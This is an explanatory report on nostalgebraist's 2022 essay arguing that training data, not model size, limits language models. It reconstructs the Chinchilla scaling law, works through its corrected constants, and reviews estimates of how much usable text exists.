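# nostalgebraist's "chinchilla's wild implications" (2022): the argument that data limits language models

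## The Chinchilla paper and the post about it

"chinchilla's wild implications" is an essay about how companies train large language models, the AI systems that learn to write by predicting text. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted it to LessWrong, a discussion forum long interested in AI, and to its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Scaling Laws* index page dates it to 31 July 2022.

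nostalgebraist argued that training data, not model size, had become the limit on language models. The post took a formula that the AI company DeepMind had published that March and, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, describe it, used the fitted values to illustrate the idea that we might be "running out of data". The post's own text was not available for this account, which reconstructs the argument from the formula and the published papers.

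An earlier essay by nostalgebraist on the subject, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), is on the Alignment Forum's curated list.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Training uses text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on.

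At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over all positions, so it is lower when the model predicts better. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

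C ≈ 6ND.

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Doubling the number of parameters, N, means halving the amount of training data, D. The Chinchilla paper is about how best to make this tradeoff.

### The advice of 2020

The first widely followed answer was OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cut the loss by about 5%. They also found that as compute (C) increased, the optimal model size rose as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27.

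"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended, in round numbers, using ten times the compute to train a model 5 times larger on 2 times the data. The DeepMind paper later restated these figures as 5.5 and 1.8, which are the ones people usually quote. With a thousand times the compute, the earlier paper's exponents give a model about 155 times larger and only six or seven times the data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out an oddity in the 2020 fits. The loss falls slightly faster with more data than with more parameters, which seems to favor adding data. But larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they reach the same loss with fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues therefore concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop well before it has finished improving, at a loss about 10% above where it would eventually settle. "Big models may be more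 important than big data," they wrote.

The industry built its models accordingly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), lists the largest models of the time. The last column below is calculated by division.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
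| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

From GPT-3 to MT-NLG the parameter count tripled while the amount of text, if anything, shrank.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own advice could not hold forever. If model builders followed it, their datasets would grow so slowly that, at some compute budget, the loss predicted by the compute trend would fall below the lowest loss the data trend allows for that much text. Because the two trends contradict each other past that point, Kaplan and colleagues said that the laws must break down by then. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens,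 give or take a factor of ten.

nostalgebraist wrote about this contradiction in 2020, and expected dataset size to take over from model size as the active constraint somewhere not far past GPT-3. The reasoning was that a bigger model helps by extracting more from each token, but once it extracts nearly everything on first sight, the only way to learn more is to have more tokens. So the idea behind the 2022 post predates Chinchilla by more than a year. What it lacked was a formula that put the two contributions side by side.

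### What DeepMind did

Hoffmann and colleagues revisited how best to split compute between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models, ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

In the first method, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and, at each of 1,500 levels of compute, picked the run with the lowest loss. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained a range of model sizes at each one. Plotted against model size, the losses at a given budget form a valley, with models that are too small on the left and models that are too big for the amount of text they were trained on to the right. The third method, which matters most for the post, was to fit a single formula to the results of the other two.

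| Method | Model size grows as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each compute level | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

All three of the paper's methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should each be about 3.2 times larger.

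Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference between their results and the earlier work to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally start it high and lower it along a planned curve, and a model performs best only once the rate has come down.

Kaplan and colleagues used one learning rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and took readings along the way to stand for shorter runs. But at 20 billion tokens the learning rate is still high, and the same model would have done better if the schedule had ended there. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were. The distortion is worst at small budgets, where it makes a smaller model trained for longer look like the better choice, and it fades as the runs approach the full schedule. As a result, the optimal model size appears to grow faster with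 budget than it should.

The schedule probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Kaplan and colleagues also left the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of their count of model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. This hardly matters for Chinchilla, where the table is under 1% of the model. But one of the smallest models in the 2020 paper had about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. Later replications have put more weight on differences of this kind than on the schedule. Whatever the explanation, the equal-growth result is the one that has held up.

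### The test

By the new estimates, the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher would have been best used on a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, close enough that the paper treats them as equal.

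The smaller model, Chinchilla, did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year after the paper, to be 63.4%. Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of varied text.

Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens, and a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training, so the experiment was not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimiser and precision changes alone clearly improved a 680-million-parameter model, so those changes may explain some of Chinchilla's lead.

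A smaller comparison in the paper's appendix is better controlled. It uses two models trained with 10^21 operations each and with the same batch size, peak learning rate and proportions. One has 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that the 2020 law recommends, and the other has 2.80 billion, close to the paper's own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. At large scale, though, the evidence was only two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, as the paper acknowledges.

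### The Chinchilla law

The formula from the third method is now usually called the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. It exists because text is not fully predictable: even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. A/N^α is the model-size term, the extra loss from having finitely many parameters. B/D^β is the data term, the extra loss from training on finitely many tokens. The paper's appendix gives the fitted constants as

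E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28.

The exponents control how slowly each term shrinks. Halving the model-size term takes about 7.7 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times the tokens.

The most important feature of the formula for the post's thesis is that the two terms are added. N appears in one and D in the other, so a bigger model doesn't reduce the data term. With a fixed amount of text, even an infinitely large model cannot get a loss below E + B/D^β. If the data term is the larger one for real models, most of the remaining improvement would come from more text. Readers can check which is larger by calculating both terms from the constants.

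The constants also determine the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. At the optimum, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. If one lowered it more, shifting compute towards that one would reduce the loss. Combined with C = 6ND, this condition implies that the optimal model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). These formulas give the third method's near-equal exponents.

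The formula is a fit to experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues said they hoped that better training methods would raise its exponents. The fit also assumes fresh text. The runs behind it made less than one full pass (an epoch) through the dataset, so every token counted in D was new to the model. The formula doesn't cover what happens when a developer runs short of text and reuses it.

And the constants themselves turned out to be off. There was a hint of this in the paper: for a 67-billion-parameter model the first method recommends 1.5 trillion tokens and the third 4.1 trillion. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered much of the original data from the paper's plots and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their preprint, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), gives two reasons. DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best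 answer, and the paper had rounded the constants so far that the predictions shifted. The corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

This result agrees with the first two methods and with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthens the main finding. But nostalgebraist's post, written two years earlier, relied on the old values, and the data exponent changed the most, from 0.28 to 0.37.

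### Readers before the post

DeepMind's paper came out on 29 March 2022. nostalgebraist posted a link to it on LessWrong two days later, and a discussion followed there and on the Alignment Forum. The NeurIPS conference published the paper later that year as *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*.

Much of the early discussion was about forecasts. One well-known method of predicting advanced AI fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, then estimated when someone could afford to train a model that size. If each parameter now needed more text, the predicted date moved later. But developers had just learned how to get a better model from the same budget, which should bring advanced AI closer. One participant agreed that actual timelines should shorten unless finding enough data became a practical problem.

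Others asked whether DeepMind could simply keep training Gopher. That was hardly practical, because by the paper's first method a model that size needed about 17 times the compute Gopher had received. Some readers predicted that nobody would have reason to build a larger model for years. An early objection to the worry about data was that a developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again.

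In May, a short post by alyssavance, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, rewrote the Chinchilla law as a function of compute and compared it with the 2020 trend. The older curve is a pure power law, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows, while the new one flattens out at 1.69. alyssavance did not find this very surprising, since Kaplan and colleagues had said that their trend must level off eventually. alyssavance also thought it unclear how loss translates into practical performance.

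## Which term of the loss is larger

The argument that data limits language models starts by comparing the model-size term with the data term, to see which made up more of the loss that a developer could still remove from the large models of 2022. The sums below were calculated from the formula for this report, not quoted from nostalgebraist's post.

For Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give

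model-size term = 406.4 / (280 × 10^9)^0.34 = 0.052

data term = 410.7 / (300 × 10^9)^0.28 = 0.251

Adding the irreducible loss gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. The data term is 83% of the part above 1.69. The same sums for three other models give:

| Model | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Data term's share of removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 | 80% |
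| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 | 83% |
| MT-NLG | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 | 86% |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 66% |

DeepMind fitted the law using its own text and tokenizer. The rows for GPT-3 and MT-NLG are therefore predictions for models with the same parameter and token counts trained by DeepMind's methods, not losses that OpenAI or Microsoft measured.

The predicted loss falls by only 0.012 from GPT-3 to MT-NLG. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.054 lower than MT-NLG's, with about a third less training compute.

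Even at the compute-optimal split, the data term is 1.2 times the model-size term (the ratio α/β), because it shrinks more slowly. A larger data term therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model is short of data. For Gopher, however, the data term is 4.8 times the model-size term, and an extra 1% of tokens would have lowered the loss about four times as much as an extra 1% of parameters, for the same added compute. On the published constants, the premise holds easily for GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG.

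### A model with unlimited parameters

As N grows without limit, the model-size term goes to zero. On Gopher's 300 billion tokens that leaves a loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, which is slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

Taken at face value, this means that no model, however large, could have matched Chinchilla's loss by training on the 300 billion tokens that most developers were using. As developers scaled up from GPT-3 to MT-NLG, they were approaching the lowest loss possible with that much data, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, had already gone below it.

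But the margin is only 0.0045. The irreducible loss is the same for both models. Compared with the model with unlimited parameters, Chinchilla's loss is 0.083 higher because it has finitely many parameters, and 0.088 lower because it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. With 320 billion tokens, the unlimited model would match Chinchilla. The margin is so small that the result depends on the third decimal place of the exponents, and the paper prints only two.

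A less fragile comparison is to keep Gopher at 280 billion parameters and train it on about 690 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts the same loss of 1.941. By these constants, a bit more than twice the text would lower Gopher's loss as much as infinitely many parameters would.

### Refitting the law

For the corrected fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues took the results of individual training runs from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. Each dot is one run. Its position gives the model's size and training compute, from which the number of tokens can be calculated, and its colour gives the loss. The researchers converted the page to a vector graphics file and read off each dot's coordinates and colour. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the losses are accurate to about 0.01.

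This gave them 245 runs. They excluded five that used extremely little text for the model's size and had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. They then fitted the same formula to the other 240. The new constants gave predictions closer to the measured loss than the published constants did for 90% of the runs.

The published error bars had also looked suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up.

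The paper's source file contains more precise constants from the same fit, with E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Rounding β to 0.28 inflates the data term by 14% at 300 billion tokens, because the exponent applies to such a large number.

### The sums again

The table below repeats the sums with both versions of DeepMind's fit and with the refitted constants.

| | Published constants | Same fit, less rounded | Refitted constants |
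|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: model-size term | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Gopher: data term | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla: model-size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla: data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla: predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Unlimited parameters on 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.914 | 1.949 |

The last two rows change order when the constants are rounded less. In DeepMind's original fit, the model of unlimited size has a loss 0.007 lower than Chinchilla's, and the refit widens the gap to 0.025. So the claim that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla comes from rounding.

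Matching Chinchilla with only 300 billion training tokens would still have wasted a lot of money. With the refitted constants, the model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's training compute.

The model-size terms hardly change between the columns, but the data term falls by almost half for Gopher, and the irreducible loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82. Much of the loss attributed to a shortage of text under the published constants is now attributed to the unpredictability of text itself.

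After the correction, Gopher's data term is still 2.6 times its model-size term and makes up 72% of the removable loss. That share is 69% for GPT-3 and 77% for MT-NLG. Adding 1% more tokens would still reduce Gopher's loss nearly three times as much as adding 1% more parameters, and training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens would reduce the loss as much as giving it unlimited parameters. Putting the five excluded runs back into the fit lowers Gopher's data term further, to about 0.08, but that is still above its model-size term of 0.05.

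The correction changes the answer for Chinchilla. With the published constants, its data term is twice its model-size term, so even the model built to fix the imbalance looks short of training text. DeepMind's fit recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at that scale, and Chinchilla had 20. With the refitted constants, the two terms are nearly equal, which is almost exactly what the compute-optimal split requires.

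The models that followed the 2020 advice had too little text for their size under every version of the constants. DeepMind's two other methods and the Chinchilla model itself support this conclusion without the formula. But the idea that data remains the larger part of the problem once a developer has balanced size and text depends on the old constants. With the new ones, a balanced model has about as much to gain from size as from text.

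### How far to trust the formula

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked the numbers used in the fit for errors. The Chinchilla paper lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models, but counts calculated from the dimensions with the standard formula differ from the listed ones by 7% on average and by as much as 15%. The researchers refitted the law with three versions of the counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

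They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changes A. Adding a fixed number to every count has a more serious effect, because it changes the counts of small models by a much larger proportion, and the recommended ratio then drifts as compute grows. The constants in the data term stayed within their error bars throughout the test. This suggests that the refitted sums are robust to mistakes in counting parameters, but it doesn't show that the law holds for models much larger than those used to fit it.

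In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the law to small training runs and compared its predictions with larger ones. In their own experiments, on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the predictions were good up to about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, but got worse quickly at 100 times and beyond. They saw the same trend in DeepMind's data. The law describes those runs well when fitted to all of them, but when they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for runs with 50 times the compute were noticeably inaccurate.

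The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed compute budgets was 3 × 10^21 operations, and Chinchilla used nearly 200 times that. Some of the paper's other runs may have been larger, but every loss in the tables above is still a long extrapolation, so differences in the third decimal place mean very little.

Simpler methods aren't obviously better. In *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of forecasting, the Chinchilla formula predicted loss at larger budgets more accurately than a plain power law did, but it was no more accurate at predicting the best model size.

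It is hard to tell which term is larger, partly because quite different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the law by the usual procedure to four sets of training runs, including the one recovered from the Chinchilla paper. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

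The formula's shape may also be wrong, which would especially affect the unlimited-parameters calculation. Adding the two terms assumes that extra parameters help equally whether text is plentiful or scarce. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) tested this on two grids of models, one with 404 combinations of size and data and one with 134. It found that raising both lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. The Chinchilla law was accurate in the middle of the grid but off by several percent at the corners, where a model had far too much of one and too little of the other. For comparison, the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is about 3%.

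If extra parameters help less when text is scarce, a model with unlimited parameters and 300 billion tokens would probably do worse than the formula predicts, because it has the lowest possible ratio of tokens to parameters. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside are some evidence for this. They had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were much higher than the refitted law can explain. So the refit removes the original reason for thinking that Chinchilla beats every model trained on 300 billion tokens, but it isn't strong evidence that such a model could beat Chinchilla.

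On DeepMind's original measurements, though, the interaction was much weaker, and the formula from Videau and colleagues did no better than the Chinchilla law. Their results also cast some doubt on estimates of the irreducible loss. On one of their datasets, changing the formula moved the estimate from 0.45 to 0.03 and improved the fit. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not show how much of it is permanent. The percentages of "removable" loss above are uncertain for the same reason.

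### What a difference in loss is worth

Chinchilla's loss, calculated from the published constants, is 0.057 lower than Gopher's. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from 13.6% to 14.4%.

Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on the MMLU exam questions. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%. But both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, and Chinchilla did worse on MMLU's college mathematics questions, with 32% to Gopher's 37%.

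Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A gain of 0.057 could come from a slight improvement on every token or from an improvement of 5.7 on one token in a hundred, and the average would be the same. The gain also varied a lot with the kind of text. Chinchilla's error was 3.5% lower than Gopher's on the Pile's web pages and 16% lower on its collection of old books. Hoffmann and colleagues advised some caution about these comparisons, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely to include the test passages.

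## How much text was needed and how much there was

A large data term is a lasting problem only if developers can't find more text, and nostalgebraist argued that they soon wouldn't be able to. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) reports that nostalgebraist estimated the stock of high-quality text and found it enough for a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would have about 112 billion parameters, well below the size of GPT-3, released two years earlier.

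### Tokens needed at each size

The table below gives the number of training tokens, in trillions, at which each model size is compute-optimal. The first two token columns come from the Chinchilla paper and its appendix. The last uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Parameters | Best run at each compute level | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
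| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 3.7 | 12.0 | 3.1 |
| 280 billion (Gopher's size) | 5.9 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| 520 billion | 11.0 | 43.5 | 8.7 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 | 94.1 | 16 |
| 10 trillion | 216 | 1,426 | 144 |

The published formula gives a text requirement about three to seven times that of the best-run method. The corrected formula gives one slightly below that method's, so the figures in the first column are more reasonable to compare with the supply.

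Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the data needed was "far beyond what is currently used to train large models". This claim is weaker than the post's because it concerns the text developers were using, not the text they could have found.

The demand for text also depends on money, because developers need only as much as they can afford to train on. A trillion-parameter model trained on 21.2 trillion tokens takes 221 times Gopher's compute, and a ten-trillion-parameter model takes about 22,500 times Gopher's.

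### What was in MassiveText

DeepMind trained both Gopher and Chinchilla on MassiveText, its own collection of web pages, books, news and code. The Chinchilla paper's appendix doesn't list token counts for each part, but it gives enough information to calculate them. MassiveWeb, DeepMind's selection of web pages, supplied 45% of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, which is 630 billion. Chinchilla went through MassiveWeb 1.24 times, so it must contain about 630 / 1.24 = 508 billion tokens.

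The same calculation works for the other parts. *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher paper (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), reports the counts in the last column directly.

| Part of MassiveText | Share of Chinchilla's training | Epochs | Tokens, calculated | Tokens, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb | 45% | 1.24 | 508 billion | 506 billion |
| Books | 30% | 0.75 | 560 billion | 560 billion |
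| C4 (another web collection) | 10% | 0.77 | 182 billion | 182 billion |
| News | 10% | 0.21 | 667 billion | 676 billion |
| GitHub (code) | 4% | 0.13 | 431 billion | 422 billion |
| Wikipedia | 1% | 3.40 | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Total | 100% | | 2.35 trillion | 2.35 trillion |

The best-run method gives about 21 tokens per parameter, so MassiveText's 2.35 trillion tokens would be enough for a model of 112 billion parameters, 1.6 times Chinchilla's size. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the same ratio to the post, which suggests that nostalgebraist's estimate of the stock was close to the size of MassiveText. Training such a model would take less than three times Chinchilla's compute, so if MassiveText was all the good text available, the shortage was very near.

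Some kinds of text would run out sooner. A developer using Chinchilla's mix of sources would run out of new MassiveWeb pages after 1.1 trillion training tokens, and of C4 and books before 1.9 trillion. News would last for nearly 7 trillion and code for more than 10 trillion. Chinchilla's own training had already used all of MassiveWeb and begun repeating it.

News and code make up almost half of MassiveText, but only 14% of Chinchilla's training data. Rae and colleagues at DeepMind tried seven mixtures of web pages, books and news, and chose one that took half its text from MassiveWeb because it did well on all four test sets. They held code at 3% because they wanted the models to train mainly on ordinary writing. A developer who wanted a programming model would have chosen a different mixture and had more text to train on.

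### Other collections of the time

The Pile, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, was much smaller. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the dataset's size as 825 GiB, with an average of 0.293 tokens per byte, which works out at about 260 billion tokens. The dataset combines 22 sources, including filtered web pages, medical papers, court opinions, patents and film subtitles.

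Google's GLaM, a language model from December 2021, had a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens. In the same month DeepMind described a second version of MassiveText, more than twice the size of the first. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) used this second version in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, for a model that looks up relevant passages as it writes. The table compares the three collections in billions of tokens, with the figures for GLaM taken from Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), *GLaM*.

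| | MassiveText (Gopher and Chinchilla) | GLaM | MassiveText, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 688 | 143 | 978 |
| Books | 560 | 390 | 3,424 |
| News | 676 | 650 | 237 |
| Code | 422 | none listed | 375 |
| Forums and conversations | none listed | 421 | none listed |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 2,350 | 1,607 | 5,026 |

The second version's web pages and Wikipedia articles cover ten languages, but the main difference is that DeepMind had 20 million books instead of 4 million.

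Seven months before the post, one laboratory had already described a collection of 5 trillion tokens. Counting every token, that is enough for a compute-optimal model of about 240 billion parameters, 3.4 times the size of Chinchilla, but not for one of Gopher's size, which needs 5.9 trillion. Two-thirds of the collection was books, which made up only a quarter of the training mixture that Borgeaud and colleagues used. The 1.6 figure was too low even by the published record of the time, but that record did support the claim of a shortage at a somewhat larger model size.

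### Text collected and text that existed

A bigger problem with these counts is that nobody was trying to collect everything. In MassiveText's datasheet, a standard form describing how a dataset was built, Rae and colleagues state that the collection is a random sample from a larger set. For sources with "too much data to be useful", such as the web, they took only some of the documents. Training Gopher required only 13% of what they kept, so they had little reason to keep more.

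Counts of usable text also depend heavily on how the text is filtered. Rae and colleagues considered the vast majority of text on the web too poor for training, since much of it is machine-generated or written to attract search engines. They removed pages that were repetitive, consisted almost entirely of bullet points, had fewer than 50 words, or contained fewer than two words from a short list that includes "the" and "of". Then they deleted near-copies of the remaining pages.

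These filters helped. When Rae and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the output of each stage, filtering and removing duplicates both lowered the loss on text from outside the collection. But other reasonable filters give very different totals. Du and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, and sampled mainly from the pages it scored highly. They got 143 billion tokens of web text, less than a third of MassiveWeb.

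The supply of text also depends on language. MassiveText's makers discarded non-English documents, and about 99% of the remaining text, excluding code, was English. Only around 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, are in English. Whether the rest counts as supply depends on how much a model learns about one language from training on text in another.

Some errors instead overstate how much text there was. Adding up the collections in the table would count Wikipedia three times, and any books and news articles they share more than once. Removing duplicate documents also leaves some duplicate passages. The MassiveText datasheet reports "a lot of redundancy" within documents that are otherwise different.

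The choice of tokenizer hardly changes the token count for ordinary writing. Rae and colleagues found that GPT-2's larger vocabulary fit 1% to 3% more text into each token than their own, and 13% more for code. Filtering changes the count far more, as does including text that companies had gathered but never described in a paper.

### Estimating the whole stock

Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, set out to improve on the post's estimate. In their first version, from October 2022, they counted words instead of tokens (a word is usually a little more than one token) and treated high-quality text separately from everything else.

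For high-quality text, they estimated three sources directly:

- 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words in digital books
- 600 billion to 1 trillion words in scientific papers
- 320 billion to 4.2 trillion "words" of public code

They then looked at what developers put into the Pile, MassiveText and the training data for Google's PaLM model, and assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality collection. That gave a total of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

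The weakness of this method is that it assumes good web pages will keep roughly the share they had in existing collections, rather than counting them. The estimate therefore can't rise if the web turns out to contain far more usable text than anyone had extracted. Even so, it was about four times the size of MassiveText.

The researchers combined five rough models to estimate how much text of any quality there was, and got a range of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion. Reaching the top of the range would require something like recording everyone's messages and phone calls.

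To estimate when the text would run out, they projected the size of training datasets in two ways. One continued the historical trend of more than 50% growth a year. The other estimated how much compute developers would have and calculated the compute-optimal amount of text to train on. The stock of text was growing by only about 7% a year, so under either projection the datasets would eventually be as large as the stock. The central estimates for when this would happen were 2024 for high-quality text and 2032 or 2040 for text in general, depending on the projection.

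The 2024 revision no longer gives a separate date for high-quality text. A 2023 paper on the RefinedWeb dataset had reported that models trained only on well-filtered web pages could outperform models trained on curated collections. If so, good text isn't limited to the books and papers that the first version could count, and the earlier date loses most of its basis.

The revision also measures the web more directly. Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words of varying rarity, measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb's pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from individual words are noisy, but their median was 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl has about 75 billion pages.

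Documents in MassiveWeb average about 840 tokens, and web pages in the Pile average about 1,300. At those lengths, 250 billion pages would hold 210 to 325 trillion tokens, around a hundred times the size of MassiveText, though a strict filter would remove most of those tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues tested how much the estimate depends on language. In one survey, English makes up 20% of the web, not 45%, which would mean their word counts came from an unrepresentative sample. Correcting for that would raise the total by a factor of 2.25 at most, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

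With the new stock, they expected developers to be using all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date comes one or two years earlier if developers train models on more text than is compute-optimal.

Using all private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. From the number of users and the average length of posts, the researchers estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. They scaled these figures up by each site's share of web traffic and concluded that closed platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens in all, and messaging apps about the same. Using all this text would also seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of it.

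### Later datasets and training runs

Developers soon found much more web text than the 2022 collections contained. In 2023 Together AI released RedPajama-v2, an open dataset of 30 trillion tokens, nearly 13 times the size of MassiveText. FineWeb, from 2024, is a stricter test of the premise because its makers cleaned it and removed duplicates. *ExPe* (2025) describes FineWeb as having over 15 trillion tokens of English text, all from Common Crawl, while MassiveWeb and C4 together had 0.7 trillion.

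Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so a large part of FineWeb was probably already online when nostalgebraist wrote. The early counts were low mainly because developers had not yet tried to extract the rest.

Training runs have grown as well, and by the 2024 revision the largest datasets had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 on about 6.1 trillion, not counting the much smaller amounts used afterwards to teach them to follow instructions. Both are open model families from 2025, and neither is among the largest models of its time. These figures count tokens processed, which may include repeated or machine-written text, so they don't show how much unique human writing was used.

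SmolLM3 has only about 3 billion parameters, so 20 tokens per parameter would be 60 billion tokens. It was trained on nearly 190 times that many. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users may keep training one long past the compute-optimal point, which can increase demand for text even when models don't get larger.

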